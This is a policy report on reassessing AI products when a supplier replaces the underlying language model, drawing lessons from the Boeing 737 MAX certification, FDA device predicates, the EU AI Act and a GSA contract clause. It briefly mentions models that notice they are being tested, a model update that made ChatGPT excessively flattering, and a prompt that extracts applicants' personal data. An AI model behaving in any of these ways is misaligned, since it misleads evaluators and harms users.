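Testers can still make the comparison fairer by counting the runs in which each version mentions being tested, reporting results with and without those runs, and writing more realistic scenarios, for example by adapting records of ordinary use. They then have to run both versions on the new scenarios, because the successor's result on a realistic test is not comparable with the predecessor's old result on a test that was easy to recognize as one.

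### What carries over, and what doesn't

Records of how a company works usually transfer best. A procedure for handling complaints or checking training data doesn't depend on which model the company sells, so an assessor mainly has to confirm that the staff also followed it for the successor. But these records are weak evidence of how a system behaves.

Lists of hazards also transfer well, provided the developer treats them as a starting point. A new model seldom removes the ways a hiring tool can harm applicants, but its new abilities may add others. If the new model can read images, for example, a vendor that reused its old list unchanged would overlook instructions hidden in them.

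After a change of model, a vendor can reuse its test questions but needs the new model's answers to them. Keeping the same 1,000 rated CVs and pass marks makes it possible to compare the two versions. However, test suites become less useful over time. The successor's developer may have included the questions in its training data, or both versions may score so close to 100% that the test no longer shows a difference between them. A vendor can keep some test cases private and add new ones each year, running the old version on them while that version is still available.

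Measurements of the old system's behaviour are the least reusable evidence. They include accuracy, failure rates, resistance to attack and how well people work with the system, which are often the results buyers and regulators care about most. After a change of model, the old figures are useful mainly as a target for the successor to meet.

The exception is a change that doesn't affect the system's behaviour. If the vendor moves exactly the same model, prompts and settings to a new server, it can rerun a sample of the old tests and check that the outputs match. If they do, the vendor has good reason to keep the rest of the results.

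## Aircraft and medical devices that inherited earlier approvals

For decades, aviation regulators have decided how much of an old approval a new version of an aircraft can keep. Medical-device regulators have done the same for implants and software. Both fields have had serious failures in which the company apparently followed the rules for successor products.

### How an aircraft design keeps its approval

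A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes the design usually applies to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one. Another company that wants to modify the aircraft, for example by fitting a more powerful engine, can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the modification.

Several companies may modify the same aircraft. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written largely by industry members of a committee chartered by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to treat such combinations. If one modification works only together with another, the applicant must evaluate them as a single change. If the modifications are independent, the installer must check that they are compatible.

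The "changed product rule" determines which safety requirements a modified aircraft must meet. The FAA adopted it in 2000 because, as the U.S. Department of Transportation put it, there was a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the official online text, first separates minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. For a major change, the applicant must generally show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. It may use older requirements in three situations:

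- The FAA finds that the change is not significant, taking earlier design changes into account. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.
- The FAA finds that the change doesn't affect the part in question.
- The change does affect the part, but meeting the newer requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

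A changed aircraft needs a new type certificate only if the change is extensive enough to require a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft complies (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*).

The FAA's original rule required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied. In 2012 the agency narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the FAA had never intended applicants to recertify the entire product.

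### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of that design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an industry analyst's 2011 estimate that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the existing one about $3 billion. Airbus was already selling a re-engined competitor.

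Boeing's application for the 737 MAX listed 201 differences from the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA found that they were a significant change, so current requirements applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. One exception concerned the cockpit's warning system. Boeing's other airliners had a central display that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical, and the FAA agreed. According to an internal Boeing presentation from June 2012, success depended partly on convincing the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming". Some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two later crashes.

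The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the purpose of MCAS as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall.

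A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. The first safety issues listed in the FAA (2021) review are the use of one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS's ability to repeat its commands.

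### What the certification missed

The FAA asked a panel of specialists from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries or regions to examine the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The panel thought the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond.

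The clearest example is the sensor, which fell outside the review of "the change and areas affected by the change" because Boeing had not changed it and none of the changes affected it. But MCAS relied on the sensor, so a fault in it could now move the tail. The panel recommended that applicants also examine "areas affecting a change".

Boeing presented its changes to the FAA one by one, and the certification documents never described MCAS as a complete function. Different groups at the FAA received different pieces of information about it. The panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabilizer. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The description of MCAS was also removed from the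 draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the system.

Some of the assumptions were as old as the aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. In ten seconds, the stabilizer would move 2.7 degrees. Three of the four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots that dates to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies supporting the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times.

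The changed product rule only partly explains the crashes. Under the rule, nobody had to re-examine the old sensor, but that doesn't explain why Boeing let new software depend on only one. As MCAS became more powerful during certification, Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure. Similar failures can occur with a completely new aircraft. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a new design, in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and investigators later found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight.

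### What changed afterwards

In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to review the changed product rule. AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* notes that the same law tightened oversight of work delegated to manufacturers.

An international group of regulators responded in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) by proposing to compare an aircraft with the originally certified design when deciding whether it needs a new type certificate. A later version could become the reference only if the whole aircraft had met all the requirements of its time without exceptions. The group also considered setting a date after which nobody could amend an old certificate. MITRE, a research organisation that studied the idea for the FAA, advised against it, and the group agreed. MITRE preferred to identify the most safety-critical requirements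 and limit how far applicants could negotiate over them.

The 2024 committee generally opposed using any reference design other than the version being changed, but it wanted accumulated changes to count toward whether a change is significant. In its example, a manufacturer increases an aircraft's maximum weight by 9%, updates the cockpit displays, and then increases the weight by another 10%. If the affected parts have not had to meet newer requirements in the meantime, the FAA should assess an increase of 19%. Regulators have traditionally used 10% to separate significant from non-significant changes, so assessing only the latest increase could give a different result.

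The committee also proposed a test for when a modified airliner needs a new type certificate. The modification would have to affect at least three of five characteristics: the main physical configuration, the size or shape of the airframe, critical systems, the type of propulsion, and thrust or weight, with a 45% threshold for the last. New software such as MCAS would affect at most one of these, and the committee accepts that a change to an aircraft's systems would never be enough by itself.

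None of this has become law. By August 2026 the FAA had amended the main section of the changed product rule only once since the crashes, in 2024, to add fuel-efficiency requirements. The requirement for a new type certificate still has its wording from 2000. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), submitted in July, makes further recommendations. In June 2026 the FAA separately proposed changes to its airworthiness standards, which it expects will make certifying new and changed aircraft faster and cheaper without reducing safety.

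### Medical devices cleared by comparison

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale go through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the evidence shows it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers often show equivalence without a clinical trial.

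The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with a still older device. These chains can go back to products sold before 1976, when Congress created the system. The FDA had never reviewed most of those products for safety and effectiveness.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving in a metal socket. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. A device that has gone out of use can generally still serve as a predicate unless the authorities removed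 it from the market. In 2016 the FDA stopped clearing metal-on-metal hips on the basis of predicates and required manufacturers to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. Among radiology devices, the task the AI performed often changed from one predicate to the next. They considered this a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. Recalls are an incomplete measure, because a hospital may not notice that a program misses slightly more tumours than its predecessor.

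Like a long series of small software updates, a chain of comparisons can hide a large decline. Suppose 4% of the original implants fail within five years, and each new version fails 10% more often than the last. A study would need tens of thousands of patients to detect the difference between 4% and 4.4% reliably. After ten versions the failure rate would be

4% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 10.4%

Every version would look much like its predecessor, although the last one fails more than twice as often as the first.

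Aviation has some protection against approval based only on resemblance to an earlier version, because a significant change must also meet written safety requirements. With the 737 MAX, however, Boeing assessed the individual changes without anyone adequately assessing how they worked together with the parts it had kept. In both aviation and medical devices, a reviewer could approve the latest change without anyone reassessing the whole product.

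### The case for derivative approval

Manufacturers argue that stricter rules would also block improvements. The FAA committee points to small aircraft whose owners fit more powerful engines, which can help the aircraft clear obstacles. Some of these engines have 73% to 188% more horsepower than the originals. If each installation required a new type certificate for the whole aircraft, many owners would presumably keep the weaker engine. A new certificate can also require the aircraft to meet newer noise and emissions standards, which might prevent a safety improvement for reasons unrelated to safety.

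The committee's industry members would benefit from lenient rules, but MITRE and the regulators also rejected a fixed expiry date for amendments. Reusing a design also has safety advantages, because engineers know how its parts wear out, mechanics know how to repair them, and pilots need less retraining. In medicine, a clinical trial of a slightly longer bone screw would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

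Over five years, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Many of those flights were on derivative aircraft, so this excellent overall record would be hard to reconcile with the idea that derivative approval is generally reckless. It doesn't show whether derivatives are safer than new designs, because the figure doesn't compare the two.

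### What carries over to AI

The lesson about the sensor applies almost directly. Suppose a hiring tool uses an old program to extract dates from CVs, and the program sometimes gets them wrong. This does little harm while people read every CV. The vendor then installs a new language model that automatically rejects applicants with long gaps in employment. The vendor has not changed the date program, but applicants now lose interviews because of its mistakes. An impact analysis that lists only what the new model affects could miss this, so the vendor also has to list what the model depends on.

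The regulators proposed comparing each successor aircraft with the version originally assessed, which is easier to do with software. A vendor that has kept its old model can test both versions in an afternoon, while a manufacturer can't easily repeat decades of flights or wait five years after every small change to an implant.

The numerical thresholds are less useful for AI. A fuselage that grows by 40% is obviously different, but a language model can behave very differently without any visible change to the product around it. A test like the aviation committee's, under which a change to systems alone is never enough, would exempt many of the AI updates that most need reassessment.

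AI developers also cannot rely much on the exception for unaffected parts, because the effects of replacing a language model are so hard to trace. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended presuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise, a presumption that suits language models even better than aircraft.

The aviation approach is harder to apply to AI because models are replaced much more often than aircraft. The 737 MAX took almost five years to certify. A company that releases a model every two months would produce about 30 successors in that time, and a full outside review of each would be impractical. It would be more realistic to run automatic comparisons for every release and review the whole system periodically.

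Fast replacement also leaves less time for rare failures to appear. The MAX had been in service for 17 months before its first fatal crash, and many AI models don't stay in use that long. A popular chatbot can make up for some of the lost time by handling millions of conversations a day, but a hospital tool used on a few hundred patients a month can't.

AI has a practical advantage over aircraft in that a faulty upgrade can be reversed quickly. Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing corrected it and regulators checked the work. The vendor of a faulty hiring tool could restore the previous model the same day, if the model's supplier still offers it.

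## When a supplier replaces the model inside a product

When a vendor rents the language model in its hiring tool from a supplier, the supplier decides when the model changes and how long the old version remains available. The vendor is legally responsible for the tool, although the tool's most important part runs on another company's computers. The retailer that uses the tool has even less control.

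### What users can't see when a hosted model changes

Suppose a recruiter runs the same CV through a screening tool twice, and the applicant ranks 4th in May and 31st in June. The supplier may have updated the model, or the tool's vendor may have rewritten the prompt, but the recruiter cannot find out which.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea from models to whole systems, since a new threshold or screen layout can also change an output or what it means to the user.

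Update opacity does harm even if the new version is better, because recruiters don't know that their experience of the old version is out of date.

Sometimes nobody has kept a usable record of the change. In other cases the supplier has good records, but users can't see them or find them in time. Even available release notes don't help a doctor who is treating an emergency patient and can't stop to read them.

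Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosing updates, because telling users about every update would overload them and stopping updates would leave systems out of date. The thresholds can differ between groups of users. The hiring vendor's engineers might see every change, while recruiters get a message only if more than, say, 5% of a fixed set of test applicants move across the shortlist cut-off. The AI Act's test for substantial modification is too coarse for deciding what to disclose, because many changes that need no new assessment still affect how people should read the output.

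A vendor can apply a threshold only to changes it detects. If the supplier gives no warning, the vendor has to rely on rerunning the test CVs itself. Weekly reruns would reveal most large changes within seven days, but a big retailer might have screened thousands of applicants by then.

### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act determines who is responsible when several companies build or change a high-risk system. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes the system high-risk.

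CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system. The company sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This change of purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, although it hasn't altered the chat system technically.

The position is less clear if personnel staff rank candidates themselves but use the company's chatbot to summarise CVs or compare degrees, or if an AI agent starts contributing to hiring decisions though nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE considers this part of Article 25 poorly suited to such agents.

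Article 25 has no specific rule for a supplier that replaces the model inside somebody else's product. Read literally, it could make the supplier a provider, since it covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. A single update to a popular model might then make its supplier responsible for thousands of products it has never heard of. It seems more natural to treat the supplier as having changed its own model, and to leave the vendor responsible for the tool. (The one-third compute rule concerns who becomes the provider of a modified model, not of a product built on it.)

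When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate with them and provide the necessary information and any technical access that can reasonably be expected. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore include a one-sentence prohibition in its terms of use and owe nothing under this provision to a vendor that ignored it.

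A separate provision covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, including general-purpose models. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25 doesn't expressly require the supplier to promise notice before replacing a model, but this agreement is the obvious place for such a promise.

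The hiring vendor could argue that a duty to notify it is implied, because it can't judge whether a change is a substantial modification without knowing about it. The argument is good, but a vendor with twenty employees may struggle to press it against a supplier that offers everyone the same standard terms. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, which could include a notice period.

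### An approved update that unsettles other systems

Even a company that wants to give notice may not know whom to tell. In CERRE's hospital example, an approved update to one vendor's surgical risk score can disrupt another vendor's ward alarm, which uses that score to set its thresholds. A third vendor's system suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation and is more cautious with high-risk patients. A fourth vendor's system uses the ward alarm's estimates to help staff allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

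Suppose the old version of the risk score labelled 600 of 2,000 elderly patients high-risk, and the new version removes that label from 180 of them. Those 180 patients now get less cautious anaesthetic advice and looser alarm thresholds.

The new labels are more accurate, but the other vendors tested their products before the lower-risk group included such patients. If the ward alarm now misses signs that some of them are getting worse, the bed-management system may also suggest sending those patients home too early.

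All four approvals probably remain valid, although the systems together may have become less safe. The AI Act requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant" when they monitor their products after sale. But the risk score's vendor may not know that a ward alarm uses the score, and the alarm's vendor may not know that the score has changed.

The hospital is in the best position to check how the updated risk score affects the ward alarm. Before accepting the update, it could run last year's patient data through both versions of the score, feed each set of results to the alarm and count how many deteriorating patients the alarm would have caught. It would need advance notice, access to both versions and staff who can do the analysis. The hospital could also require the risk score's vendor to keep supplying the old risk labels to the other systems until their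 vendors have retested them.

### The US government's contract clause

A large buyer can use its contracts to require things that the law does not. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has done this for products built on language models. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products that process government data and have a language model as a material feature. It overrides a supplier's ordinary terms of service where the two conflict.

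*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers adopt the structure of the government contract clause. Under that clause, a contractor that plans to discontinue or replace a model must first use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model is still running. The access must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor must also supply the successor's documentation. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

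A contractor must also notify the agency of any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse or less truthful. It must do so within seven calendar days of identifying the change. If a supplier updates a model on 1 March and the contractor notices the problem on the 20th, the agency may not hear until the 27th, after using the worse version for almost four weeks. A contractor that never tests for bias may never identify an increase to report.

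The agency can run its own automated tests on the product as configured for its staff. This is more useful than testing the model alone, because the prompts and filters around it also affect the results. An agency that hasn't prepared any test cases will gain little from a 30-day evaluation window.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the performance problems. Suspension stops a bad successor from doing further harm but doesn't restore the predecessor, so staff may have to work without either model.

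GSA reached this wording after two rounds of objections. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI generally. The draft's requirements included advance notice of material changes and access to successor models, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. In June GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. The June version required only reasonable efforts to provide the 30 or 15 days of parallel access, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

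Suppliers objected to both drafts. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that small businesses using frequently updated AI platforms might struggle to keep up with the notices required by the March draft. In August the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to require notice based on risk instead of for every "material change".

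The most serious objection came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticised the June draft for assuming that the contractor owns and operates the model. The coalition's members stood to gain from lighter duties, but they were right that many contractors rent their models. Those contractors can't offer parallel access to a model that the supplier has switched off.

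The final clause makes an exception that gives the agency less protection when a company other than the contractor controls the retirement. The contractor then has five business days to pass on the notice it receives, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA had also asked for comments on model changes that covertly affect outputs while the contractor stays the same. The seven-day rule helps only if the contractor discovers such a change. The agency's right to run its own tests is probably the better safeguard, provided the agency tests regularly without waiting for a notice.

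The clause is currently GSA policy, and a formal rulemaking will follow. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the final version could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### Retirement dates and pinned versions

Most private buyers lack GSA's bargaining power and depend on the notice that suppliers choose to give. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

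Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and the model lasted 14 months. If every model lasted that long, a vendor that always switched to the newest one would have to replace its model three times during a four-year certificate.

The notice period shrinks each time a company passes on the news. A federal contractor that used its full five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days. If three companies in a chain had each taken a week to pass on the news, the last customer would have had 40 days.

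In that time, the vendor of a hiring tool might have to adapt its prompts, rerun its tests and repeat its study of human reviewers. If the replacement counted as a substantial modification, the vendor would also need a new conformity assessment. A vendor that assesses itself could probably finish in time, but a biometrics company waiting for a notified body can't control how long the decision takes.

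Notice periods differ between suppliers. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.5 Preview. Microsoft's 2025 policy for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service was to give at least 60 days' notice for generally available models and 30 days for previews. Suppliers often change these policies, so a notice period written into a contract is safer than one on a supplier's website.

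"Pinning" a version means requesting it by its exact name, which often includes a date. The retired version of Sonnet 4.5, for example, was named "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". A request that uses a general name may go to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. In 2025 Google let developers use names ending in "latest" for its Gemini models, and promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind such a name.

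Azure customers could choose automatic upgrades to each new default version, an upgrade only when the old version expired, or no automatic upgrade. Under the last option, the product stopped working when Microsoft retired the model. Though inconvenient, this is arguably safer than an automatic upgrade for a high-risk system, such as one that ranks applicants, because an untested successor can't take over automatically.

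Pinning a model version doesn't hold constant everything that affects its answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that faults in its systems for running Claude had made some of the model's answers worse in August and September of that year. Such faults could affect even customers who had pinned a version. A supplier may also change the filters around a pinned model.

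Testing tools can disappear as well. Developers use OpenAI's Evals dashboard and API to test models, but OpenAI scheduled both to shut down on 30 November 2026. A vendor that relied on them and faced a model retirement in the same period would have had to rebuild its testing process before it could compare the old model with the new one. A vendor can reduce this risk by keeping test cases and scoring methods in its own files.

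A vendor can avoid forced retirements by running a model with public weights on its own computers. The vendor then decides when to change versions, but has to pay for the hardware and deal with security problems itself.

### What has to outlast the old model

A model's decisions still need to be explainable after the model is replaced. Suppose the hiring tool rejects an applicant in March, the vendor replaces the model in May, and the applicant complains in November. The vendor then needs to know which model, prompt and settings produced the ranking, and what output the recruiter saw.

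Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but the minimum is only six months. In November, the vendor could still have a full description of the old tool but no record of how it ranked this applicant. It makes sense to keep the relevant logs for as long as people can bring legal claims, as far as privacy law allows.

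GSA's clause requires contractors to provide summaries of certain recorded actions, such as which sources the system consulted and which model handled a request. These summaries are useful when a product sends different requests to different models. But the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so an agency should check what the system records before it needs that information.

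The duty to report incidents also continues after a replacement. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning about them. If the vendor discovers in November that the old model unlawfully discriminated against older applicants, it must report this even though it has since replaced the model. It should also check whether the successor has the same fault.

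A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This duty applies to the vendor of the hiring tool, but the company that supplies the model has no corresponding duty to the vendor and could retire the model while the investigation is under way.

Good logs can't fully replace a working copy of the old model. To test for age discrimination, investigators might change only the birth date on a CV and see whether its rank changes. Stored outputs can't show this, because nobody ran the altered CV at the time.

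In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps the weights as evidence, but it doesn't give customers a right to run a retired model. A vendor could ask for a contract that gives investigators limited access to the model for, say, two years after retirement.

GSA's deletion rules could hinder such investigations. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential information, but it could destroy the only working copy of a system whose decisions somebody later challenges. The agency therefore has to decide before the contract ends what to preserve.

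Rollback is easier when one company controls both versions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. When a vendor rents its model, the old version may still run but no longer work properly with the rest of the product. For example, the successor may have rebuilt the product's search index with embeddings (numerical representations of text) that are incompatible with the old model's.

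A vendor can prepare for a rollback by keeping the old prompts, filters and index with the old model's version name, and by practising the rollback before release. It should also include rollback among the planned changes in its first conformity assessment. Otherwise, it might have to work out during an emergency whether restoring the old version is itself a substantial modification.

### When security fixes and costs get in the way

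Parallel access can conflict with an urgent repair. Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes the hiring tool's model reveal other applicants' personal data. Keeping the old model running for 30 days so that customers can evaluate its successor would leave that data exposed.

The "reasonable efforts" wording in GSA's clause is probably flexible enough to allow an immediate replacement. A contract could explicitly permit emergency changes with same-day notice and require the supplier to keep the old version in an isolated environment where customers can still test it. Rollback is of limited use here because restoring the old version would also restore its vulnerability. If the successor is faulty too, the retailer may have to go back to reading CVs by hand.

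If a supplier's notice describes a weakness in detail while some customers are still using the affected version, attackers may learn how to exploit it. The supplier could reasonably give customers the test results first and hold back the technical details until everyone has moved to the new version.

Old models also cost money to run. A supplier that releases a model every two months and keeps each one available for a year has six versions in service at once. If it kept them for three years, it would have 18. Some would have very few customers, but all would need hardware and security work.

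Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model ready to answer requests. Suppliers could therefore run the old and new versions together for a month or two, then store the old one offline for several years and restore it when an investigator needs it. Restoring it would take some work, because the supplier would also have to preserve the software that ran it.

If a replacement goes so badly that the government terminates the contract for cause and moves to another product, GSA's final clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the value of the affected order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this cap among the changes that GSA made in June after industry pushback. If decommissioning cost $800,000 on a $2 million order, the contractor would owe up to $500,000 and the agency would have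 to pay the remaining $300,000.
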